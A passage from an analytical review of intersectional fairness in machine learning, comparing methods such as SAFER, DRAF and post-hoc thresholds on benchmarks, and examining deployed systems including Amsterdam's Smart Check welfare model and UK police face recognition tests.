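| ACS Public Coverage | 71 | 25,000 | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524, 0.531 |

SAFER has the lowest log loss on all five datasets, but the size of its lead varies. A useful baseline for judging that lead is a model that predicts the base rate for everyone, which has a log loss of 0.560 on Adult and 0.693 on COMPAS. In a smaller set of runs, the ordinary network scored 0.334 and 0.613. On Adult, SAFER lost roughly a fifth of the network's advantage over this baseline, the squared-gap penalty about a third, and the worse version of fairret more than half. On COMPAS, SAFER lost about 15% and the squared-gap penalty 26%.

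On German Credit, SAFER and the squared-gap penalty are practically tied, and they had almost nothing to correct. After an adjustment for the number of tests, the ordinary network had on average 0.3 statistically significant gaps among 31 groups, compared with 27 among 35 on COMPAS and 61 among 221 on Adult. German Credit mainly tests whether a penalty does harm when the data show no clear disparity.

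The comparison favours SAFER in some respects. SAFER approximates the disparity measure during training, whereas the other penalties also act on gaps that the measure does not count. SAFER also had its own rule for choosing which version of the network to keep during training. This rule rejected versions whose log loss on validation data was much worse than the best, while the other penalties used their standard rules. The reported penalty weights were chosen by their test results, but a developer would have to choose a weight before seeing the test data and might miss the target.

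On COMPAS, the paper makes a small error in favor of the squared-gap penalty. It counts the penalty as having halved the disparity at 0.0661, although the limit was 0.0646. A weight that met the limit would probably have had a slightly higher log loss.

Three older methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, did not halve the disparity on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit at any setting. That algorithm did halve it on Taiwan Credit and ACS, but with log losses above 0.62, worse than a constant prediction. These results are weak evidence against the algorithm because the older methods did not all use the same network, and log loss heavily penalizes an algorithm that mixes yes-or-no classifiers instead of estimating probabilities.

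None of these results directly concerns the FPR. The paper gives formulas for a version of SAFER that covers both the FPR and the FNR, but the comparison uses only the FNR. On Adult, FPR gaps should be easier to estimate than FNR gaps because three quarters of the labels are negative, so the average group has about 15 negative labels and 5 positive ones.

### Which parts of the method matter

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also tests SAFER with one component removed at a time. The first is the steep sigmoid, which approximates the yes-or-no decision. Without it, the penalty compares average predicted probabilities. When the disparity on Adult was reduced to about 0.001, log loss was about 0.43 with the full method and about 0.57 without the sigmoid, which is slightly worse than the 0.560 of a constant prediction. On COMPAS, the two versions differed in log loss by only 0.01 to 0.02.

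Raw probabilities can still work when the task is easier. Monnier and colleagues use them in their penalty, and on Adult with eight cells, the gaps between actual decisions shrank as the penalty's weight rose. Their standard was lenient, though, allowing any two cells to differ by up to 20 percentage points. Both papers found that a penalty on probabilities helps, but their results differ on how much. SAFER's test shows the limits better because it is harder, with 228 groups and far less data.

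The second component is the gate, which holds back the penalty on gaps that could be noise. Removing it did the most harm on German Credit:

| Penalty weight | Log loss with the gate | Log loss without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

A constant prediction would score 0.61 on this dataset, so at the highest weight the ungated penalty had ruined the model by responding to noise. A developer who tuned the weight carefully would have noticed the damage and chosen a small weight. The gate is therefore best seen as protection against a badly chosen weight. On COMPAS, removing the gate made no difference. On Adult, removing it made no difference up to a weight of 1, but the ungated version lost accuracy at higher weights.

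The small ungated term matters when the penalty weight is high. On COMPAS, the disparity stopped falling at about 0.060 without the term, but reached 0.018 with it at a weight of 100.

The gate should help most when some disparities are well established and others are not, because training can then concentrate on the well-established ones. The paper tested this on simulated data in which some groups had a true positive rate 15 points too low. Among the larger disadvantaged groups, with about 200 positive labels each, the part of the gap beyond the margin of error was 7.4 points under ordinary training. At similar log losses, it was 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 without the gate and 4.3 with the squared-gap penalty. These are averages over ten runs, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The same benefit did not appear on Adult or COMPAS.

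Another experiment replaced SAFER's likelihood-ratio statistic with the Wald statistic. Overall results were similar, but on the Adult dataset the Wald version concentrated the penalty on the wrong groups. Tiny groups with an estimated standard error close to zero accounted for 99% of the penalty, although they made up only 2.7% of all groups.

The paper also reports that when SAFER is retrained for decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, its benefit on COMPAS persists from 0.2 to 0.9. I would not put much weight on this, because the retrained model's accuracy was 63% at a threshold of 0.5 but below 54% at every other threshold. Half the labels in the dataset are positive, so a model that gives nearly everyone the same decision would have about 50% accuracy and small gaps between groups. The evidence is better on Adult, where accuracy stayed between 78% and 84% for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8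 and the disparity was never higher than under ordinary training.

### Limits on millions of groups

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* uses a constraint instead of SAFER's penalty, and it does test the false positive rate. Its five datasets come from the 2018 ACS for California. The number of groups ranges from 1,229 (four protected attributes) to 56 million (twelve). For each dataset, the experiment draws 20,000 people, trains a linear classifier on half and tests it on the other half, and repeats this five times.

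The constraint limits Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted deviation to 0.01. The classifiers met this limit almost exactly on the training data. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest, and negligible on some datasets. On the public coverage task, Kearns and colleagues' program was less accurate than these classifiers and exceeded the limit even on the training data, although it often ran for almost twice the four hours allowed.

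The constraint has no effect on more than 99% of the 56 million groups. With 10,000 people in training, the size weighting prevents any group with 100 or fewer negative labels from breaking a limit of 0.01. Each person belongs to about 4,100 groups, for a total of about 41 million memberships, so at most 410,000 groups can have 100 or more members.

The guarantee in effect covers large groups. That need not be a flaw, since 10,000 people are too few to estimate the error rates of most of the groups. On one task, migration between homes, ordinary training already met the limit of 0.01, so the experiment had to use 0.005 for there to be anything to correct.

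### Equal error rates against equal false negative rates

Most of these experiments target one kind of rate and report that the gaps in that rate shrink. Monnier and colleagues also checked the other rates. In one experiment on Adult, their penalty measured the mutual information between a person's cell and whether the prediction was correct, which is zero when all eight cells have the same error rate.

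The penalty shrank the gaps in error rates towards zero, as intended. But the gaps in true positive rates, and therefore in false negative rates, widened for some pairs of cells, and the gaps in shares of positive decisions narrowed only slightly. The gaps in error rates had not been large to begin with, since no two cells differed by more than 20 points under the ordinary model.

The identity that links the rates shows how this can happen. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a high income:

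| | Men | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| FPR | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| FNR | 35% | 45% | 100% |
| Error rate | 16.1% | 6.3% | 11.8% |

If the classifier labels every high-income woman as low-income, the gap in error rates falls from 9.8 to 4.3 points, while the gap in FNR rises from 10 to 65 points. The accuracy term discourages this, but perhaps only weakly, because only 10% of women have a positive label. A developer who cares about missed positives should penalise the FNR directly.

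Reducing gaps in false negative rates (FNR) was harder than reducing gaps in the shares of positive decisions. Bringing all FNR gaps on the Adult dataset within 20 points took a penalty weight of about 13, compared with 0.16 for the shares of positive decisions. The two weights multiply different quantities, so their ratio means little by itself. Monnier and colleagues attribute the weaker FNR results to the shortage of positive labels, especially among non-white people.

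Kim and colleagues tested equal false positive rates and equal error rates on the Adult dataset with a version of their method DRAF. DRAF trains a second model, called a discriminator, and compares its output with group membership. The classifier then learns to make its predictions less informative about membership. DRAF uses one discriminator for all the groups, so its running time grows slowly, rising by 27% when the number of cells increased from 16 to 16,384. They compared DRAF with FairICP, which also trains against a discriminator.

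| | Accuracy | FNR, marginal groups | FPR, marginal groups | FNR, cells | FPR, cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| FairICP | 80.4% | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| DRAF | 80.4% | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

Disparities are in percentage points. For marginal groups, each figure is the average deviation from the population rate, weighted by group size, for the attribute with the largest such average. For cells, each figure is the largest product of a cell's deviation and its share of the relevant labels.

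DRAF reduced every disparity more than FairICP did, at the same accuracy. Both methods lost about half of the ordinary model's accuracy advantage over marking nobody positive, which is a reason for caution about the near-zero FPR gaps. About a quarter of the labels are positive, so a model could reach 80.4% accuracy with an FPR close to zero in every group and an FNR of about 80%. The overall FPR and FNR would show how much of the improvement came from marking fewer people positive.

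### Comments that mention several identities

In text classification, a group usually consists of the comments that mention a particular identity, so a comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups. Gupta and colleagues quote a post about the disadvantages that "women and non-white people" face in hiring. The annotators assigned the post to six of the seven racial and ethnic groups on their list.

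Experiments on text often remove this overlap before training. Kim and colleagues used 3,365 comments from CivilComments and gave each one a value for sex (male, female or other), race (Black, white, Asian or other) and religion (Christian or other). Each comment therefore belongs to exactly one of 24 cells, and even a comment about both Black and white people gets a single value for race. The classifier's inputs were numerical summaries of the comments, produced by DistilBERT, a small language model.

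The experiment compared the shares of comments that the classifier marked toxic, whether or not they were toxic. A penalty on marginal groups alone did worse on the cells than DRAF or a penalty on the worst cell. When the requirement was strict, the penalty on the worst cell did slightly worse than DRAF on the marginal groups. Equal shares are a questionable goal for moderation. If comments about one group are more often abusive, the classifier can equalize the shares only by missing more of that abuse or removing more harmless comments about other groups.

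Gupta and colleagues preserve the overlap between groups by having their classifier decide separately for each group whether a post is about it. They trained the classifier with their pairwise cross-entropy penalty on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which records every group a post concerns, whether or not the post is toxic. They report smaller differences between groups than with earlier fairness losses, and competitive overall accuracy.

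In this experiment the group is itself the label, so "group accuracy" is the share of correct answers to the question "Is this post about group g?", and most of the posts are not about g. If 2% of posts are about Pacific Islanders, a detector that answers "no" for every post is right 98% of the time. Equal accuracy across groups could therefore hide a complete failure to detect posts about the rarest group.

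Gupta and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that mistaking a post about Latinos for one about Black people is as harmful as the reverse. That is a good reason to count both mistakes, but it does not address the problem of rare groups. I would report each group's false negative rate next to its accuracy.

### Adjusting decisions after training

A developer can also leave training unchanged and adjust the decision rule afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proposed doing this in 2016, using a separate and sometimes randomised threshold for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested such claims with thousands of models on several tabular datasets. None of the methods they could evaluate beat training an accurate model without any fairness requirement and then adjusting its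 thresholds.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" attributes earlier claims that new methods outperform old ones to two mistakes. Some comparisons gave the new method a better underlying model than the old one. Others compared methods that had met the fairness requirement to different degrees. The paper's remedy, "unprocessing", takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, which roughly undoes the fairness requirement. Researchers can then compare the underlying models on equal terms.

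By this standard, the main comparison in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* is fairly sound. SAFER, the squared-gap penalty and fairret all used the same network and had to reach the same target. But none of the seven methods in the paper's table adjusts thresholds, which the paper explains by saying that doing so becomes impractical when there are very many intersectional groups.

The explanation is reasonable for Adult, because thresholds for cells with a handful of positive labels would mostly fit noise. It is less convincing for COMPAS, where two races, two sexes and three age bands give only 12 cells, with an average of about 200 training examples each. A threshold for each cell would have been easy to test, and it is the obvious baseline after the results of Cruz and Hardt. I don't think it is settled that penalties are better than thresholds when groups overlap.

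Penalties have one practical advantage. Separate thresholds require the institution to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and to use it. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, describe a way around this requirement. Their method is for closed language models such as GPT-4o, whose owners do not let outsiders add a penalty to the training loss:

1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions about the label and the group, for example whether a comment is toxic and which identity it mentions.
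2. Record the probabilities that the model gives to the answers, and correct them with a logistic regression on labelled examples.
3. Use the corrected probabilities as the inputs to a small classifier, and apply a standard fairness method to that classifier.

The decision then depends on an estimate of the group instead of a recorded attribute. The approach relies on a theoretical result that the best fair classifier needs only the probabilities of the label and the group, along with any other variable in the fairness criterion. For text, where the words usually reveal the identity, two questions can be enough.

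Xian and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, including CivilComments. They combined it with three fairness methods, including the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, and report good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness throughout. With few labelled examples, the method did better than fair classifiers trained on the open models' internal representations or on the original table columns, probably because the small classifier has only a few inputs to learn from. Although the language model stays fixed, two of the three fairness methods act while the small classifier is being trained, so the results do not show that adjusting thresholds works better than penalties.

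Their measure of unequal FPRs is the largest gap between any two groups, and it assigns each input to a single group. Comments that mention several identities therefore require a separate group for every combination. Some combinations will be rare, and a maximum is sensitive to rare groups. If the true FPR is 10% everywhere, a combination with ten harmless comments still has a 7% chance of an observed FPR of 30% or more. With 50 such combinations, at least one will almost certainly reach that level. Weighting each gap by the size of the group solves this problem but hides real disparities in small groups.

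### How much of the improvement carries over to new data

In all the experiments, disparities were larger on test data than on training data, by an amount that depended on the measure. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, the worst group's disparity on the test data was slightly over the limit, and mostly below 1.5 times the limit. A limit of 0.01 allows 100 extra false positives among 10,000 people, and 1.5 times that limit is 150. Some of the excess must be noise, since the worst group is selected from up to 56 million. Weighting by group size keeps the excess small because it gives less weight to the groups with the most noise.

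Simpler classifiers generalized better in some cases. In the paper, a small penalty for each feature the linear classifier used removed more than half of the features with little effect on accuracy. When the groups were defined by linear rules, this often noticeably reduced the disparity on the test data. This fits the theory of Kearns and colleagues, in which less flexible families of classifiers have a smaller gap between measured and true disparity.

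Fairness on new data is hard to achieve for small cells. Kim and colleagues sorted cells by size and found that large cells stayed fair on test data, while medium cells did so only if the penalty included cells of their size. For small cells, including them did not reliably help. Similarly, in SAFER's simulation, the squared-gap penalty's benefit to the smallest groups mostly disappeared on new data.

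The noise can also change which method looks best. On Adult, a simple penalty on the marginal groups slightly outperformed DRAF on the test data, but the two were nearly equal on the training data. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to chance variation between the two samples. They are probably right, and DRAF's own narrow wins may also be due to chance.

### Marginal groups against cells

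A penalty that covers only the marginal groups can leave large gaps between cells. Kearns and colleagues showed this on four real datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a 2018 follow-up. They used the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues to constrain the marginal groups and compared the results with those of their own algorithm. The marginal constraints left substantial disparities in finer groups, while their own algorithm reduced these disparities considerably with a mild loss of accuracy.

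*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* gives an example on COMPAS of a penalty based on distance covariance, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. The measure works for continuous attributes such as age as well as for categories. When the penalty covered only whether defendants were white or non-white, the average predictions for those two groups moved closer together, but large differences remained between men and women and between ethnic groups within the non-white category. A penalty on sex and detailed ethnicity together made the average predictions similar across all these groups and their intersections. However, groups can have the same average predicted risk and still have different false positive rates.

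If all cells have equal rates, all marginal groups must too, but the results of Kim and colleagues seem to clash with this. When they left the marginal groups out of DRAF's penalty, the marginal disparities could grow even though the cells met the requirement. On Communities and Crime, a penalty on the worst cell also did worse than DRAF on the marginal groups.

The small size of the cells explains this. Kearns and colleagues introduced the use of 18 protected attributes on this dataset. When converted to yes-or-no values, these attributes define 262,144 possible cells, of which only 1,180 contain any communities. These average fewer than two communities each, and all but five hold at most 1% of the data. Under a size-weighted measure, each cell can therefore look fair even when a marginal group does not. Suppose a marginal group consists of 500 cells, each with 0.1% of the data and a rate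 20 points above the population rate. Each cell scores 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, which would pass almost any tolerance, but the marginal group scores 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1.

The theorem about equal cells holds for the rates themselves, but not for size-weighted scores or when the method leaves out small cells. This hardly matters with few attributes. On Adult, which has 16 cells, penalties on marginal groups, on the worst cell and on both performed about equally well. With 18 attributes, a penalty has to include the marginal groups explicitly, along with any cells large enough to measure. Kim and colleagues also recommend adding groups defined by pairs of attributes, because leaving them out made disparities between those groups slightly worse.

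## Evidence from systems in use

Benchmark experiments draw their training and test data from one fixed dataset. Once an institution uses a classifier, new people arrive, staff choose the threshold, and the decisions have consequences. Observing a system in use can therefore reveal failures that a benchmark would miss. It provides weaker evidence about what caused those failures, because institutions seldom run a second version of the system, without the fairness adjustment, on the same people.

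Some outcomes are also missing. Computing an FPR requires the number of people with negative labels, including those the classifier did not flag. A welfare office that investigates only flagged applications learns which flags were mistaken, but not how many of the other applications contained errors.

### A correlation penalty at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. Google acts against items that the classifier scores above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who followed the rules. People rate a sample of items from 0 to 1, and the average rating serves as the true label.

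A small number of users volunteered their demographic details. Google could use these in training and testing, but not when the classifier made its decisions, so it could not set a separate threshold for each group. Beutel and colleagues studied two groups and compared each with everyone outside it.

Their penalty is a weight times the absolute correlation between an item's score and its user's group membership, computed over the items with negative labels in each training batch. It is a rescaled version of the covariance proxy described earlier. For a group with a share q of the negative labels,

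correlation = √(q(1 − q)) × difference in mean scores / standard deviation of scores.

Like that proxy, it can be zero while the FPRs still differ, as Beutel and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also gives more weight to large groups, so the same difference in mean scores counts 2.3 times as much for a group with half of the negative labels as for one with 5%.

The table gives each group's FPR divided by the FPR of everyone outside it:

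| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, all negative items | 5.3 | 2.18 |
| Linear model, similar items compared | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Neural network, penalty for group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network, penalties for both groups | – | 1.11 |

The paper gives two different figures for group 2 under the unpenalised network.

The first two rows apparently describe the same model. The studied groups had more borderline cases among items with negative labels, and any classifier makes more mistakes on such cases. Beutel and colleagues therefore compared items with similar ratings, which seems to explain why the ratio for group 1 fell from 5.3 to 2.62. This adjustment is reasonable if the raters are fair, as the paper assumes. If they rate harmless items from group 1 too harshly, the adjustment hides part of the disparity.

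For group 1, switching to a neural network narrowed the gap more than the penalty did. The penalty then removed most of the remaining gap. An adversarial method, which trains a second model to guess the group, did equally well (1.04) but was less stable in training.

The result for group 2 is less encouraging. Its ratio fell to 1.11, but its own FPR did not fall, so the FPR of everyone else must have risen, which is an example of levelling down in a production classifier.

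Google did not disclose the product, the groups or their false positive rates, so a ratio of 5.3 could mean 53% against 10% or 0.53% against 0.1%. The paper also omits the penalty weight and the effect on false negatives. Its comparisons come from offline tests, averaged over ten training runs, and Beutel and colleagues had too little demographic data to examine combined groups.

### Amsterdam's choice of measure

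Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and it can delay payments. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include sex, age or nationality.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run tests on its records. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes the results for the original model. In the table, a positive label means that the application warranted investigation, and the last three rows can be calculated from the others.

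| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| FNR | 56% | 41% |
| Group error rate | 40% | 42% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This share equals (1 − base rate) × FPR. Here it differs by 4 points between the groups, while the FPR differs by 18. If the city had equalised the shares exactly with these base rates, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

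A flag was more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, so on that measure Dutch applicants had the stronger complaint. The 2016 COMPAS dispute had the same structure. ProPublica objected that the FPR was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. On ProPublica's counts, 37% of those scores were wrong for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. Both sides described the same decisions accurately but disagreed about whether fairness concerns people who do not reoffend or people who receive a high score.

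### What happened in Amsterdam's pilot

Before the pilot, the city ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants at a 30% higher rate than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

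The city then changed the weights on its training examples:

| True label | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation | more weight | less weight |
| Did not warrant investigation | less weight | more weight |

Smart Check therefore had no penalty term, but a penalty on the FPR gap works in a similar way, by making false positives more costly in the group that has too many. On the pre-pilot data, the reweighting nearly equalised the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports describes this trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the impossibility results, because they concern three rates at once. With unequal base rates, two groups can still have the same FPR and the same share of wrong flags if their FNRs differ.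 At Amsterdam's base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, for example, both groups could have an FPR of 20% and 30% wrong flags if their FNRs were 47% and 69% respectively.

The reweighting also widened the FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not examined parenthood in its bias analysis.

The pilot ran between April and August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely improved.

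The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform linked to the city, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to the pre-pilot level. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The accounts of effectiveness are harder to reconcile. Even the comparison with caseworkers is in doubt, because the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening.

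Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training examples warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this mismatch left the threshold too low. A low threshold would explain the extra flags, but it does not readily explain the reversal. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or the difference may be partly noise. Running the original model on the pilot applications would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

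In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam alderman responsible for the project, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city returned to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased too.

Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to women with a migration background. The aggregate results that the city gave Lighthouse Reports could not show whether this had happened, because they covered sex, three age cutoffs, two definitions of nationality and two of parenthood only separately, not in combination.

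### How face recognition testers summarise many groups

Face recognition has far more public data on combined groups. When a system compares photographs of two different people, a false positive is called a "false match", and the false match rate is the FPR over these comparisons.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from developers around the world. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false match rates across five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which gives 50 cells. The threshold for each algorithm produces an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. NIST then divides the highest cell rate by three different quantities:

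- **The lowest rate.** This is the ratio of worst to best. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) traces it to a proposal by NIST scientists in March 2021. A tiny denominator can make it enormous, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out.
- **The arithmetic mean of the group rates.** This ratio is more stable, but the worst group raises the mean with which NIST compares it. With 50 groups, the ratio can never exceed 50.
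- **The geometric mean.** This is the 50th root of the product of the 50 rates. One very high rate affects it less, and one low rate matters less than in the ratio of worst to best. But if any group has no false matches at all, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

NIST also reports the Gini coefficient, which depends on the gap between every pair of groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the version in ISO/IEC 19795-10. This version multiplies the usual coefficient by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of groups, so that the value is 1 when one group has all the errors.

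NIST's summary reports false negatives only for the five regions of birth. It therefore shows whether an algorithm confuses older East African women with one another unusually often, but not whether it fails to recognise them unusually often.

### The British police tests

British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search the Police National Database for people they want to identify. *Summary* (2025), a government account of tests on this algorithm, reports about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs.

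The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains the test results. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. Its FPR is the share of searches for an absent person that return at least one candidate above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the results were:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
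| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The laboratory reported rates for ethnicity and sex combined, which show that the 5.5% rate for Black people averages a very high rate for women and a low one for men. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men than for women, but the difference was not statistically significant. The report does not combine ethnicity with age, although people aged 21 to 29 had an FPR of 5.2%. The test included only 60 Black women, so splitting them into four age bands would have left about 15 in each.

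The same six cells can look more or less equal depending on the measure. The values below follow from the published, rounded rates:

| Threshold | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| FPR, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Largest pairwise gap, points | 1.2 | 9.9 | 36.9 | 63.2 |
| Largest deviation from the mean, points | 0.9 | 6.8 | 24.1 | 36.9 |
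| Worst rate ÷ best rate | undefined | undefined | 24 | 8.5 |
| Worst rate ÷ arithmetic mean | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | undefined | undefined | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Gini coefficient, ISO version | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Of the thresholds in the table, 0.85 gives the smallest gaps between groups and 0.70 the largest, yet the Gini coefficient and all the ratios improve as the threshold falls. The gaps are the better guide for the people in the database. At 0.70, most searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, and the ratios improved only because errors for other groups grew by a larger factor.

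A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives for everyone in the test. But the system then found the right person in 83% of searches for Black men, compared with 99% for Asian men. A penalty on gaps in false positive rates would have been zero at this threshold, even though the false negative rates of these two groups differed by 16 percentage points.

According to *Summary*, the setting that police used finds a true match in over 99% of searches. Based on the laboratory's figures, the threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positive rates are large.

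A false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photograph appears in the results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the top candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, the shares changed to 9% and 29%. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Black women account for only 1% of those arrests, so their share of the top candidates was still about nine times their share of searches. The calculation also uses a database with equal numbers from all six groups, unlike the real one.

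The photographs of the volunteers were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas police often search with images from security cameras and doorbells. So although the test used the same algorithm as police, it did not measure the algorithm's error rates in real investigations.

### New algorithms and new verdicts

The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and found that it made no mistakes at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, so every disparity measure based on gaps was zero there. Differences reappeared outside this range. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches, the algorithm missed 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men. If poorer images lower the scores for true matches, such misses could also occur at thresholds that produced no mistakes in the test.

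The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) reports a test of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the report rates the system "equitable" at a threshold of 55 and "not equitable" at 50. At 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the highest false positive rate for any group exceeded 1 in 1,000, the limit suggested in police guidance.

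Checking the worst group against a fixed limit avoids rewarding levelling down. The significance test is a weaker safeguard because, at a threshold of 55, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000. No plausible split of those alerts among six groups could have shown much. "Equitable" here means partly that false alerts are rare and partly that the test was too small to compare them across groups.

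How police use the results also matters. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for keeping a version they knew to be biased, because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. Official guidance treats a match as a lead that officers must corroborate. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. That month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a new law and an independent oversight body.

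### Lawful access to group labels

All these comparisons required data on which groups people belonged to. Google relied on users who volunteered the information, Amsterdam used its own records, and the British laboratory used consenting volunteers and custody data. Google's volunteers may be unrepresentative, so its ratios may not hold for all its users.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other characteristics unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not among them, but they are still personal data. Amsterdam could not give journalists individual records, so it ran their tests itself and gave them the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but outsiders had to trust the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

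Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems to process protected categories of data to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones, so developers need to check which version is in force before relying on it.

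Group labels may be missing even when their use is allowed. A penalty on cells requires all the relevant attributes for each person. Someone under 40 who gives their age but not their ethnicity can count towards the rate for people under 40, but not towards the rate for any cell that combines age with ethnicity.
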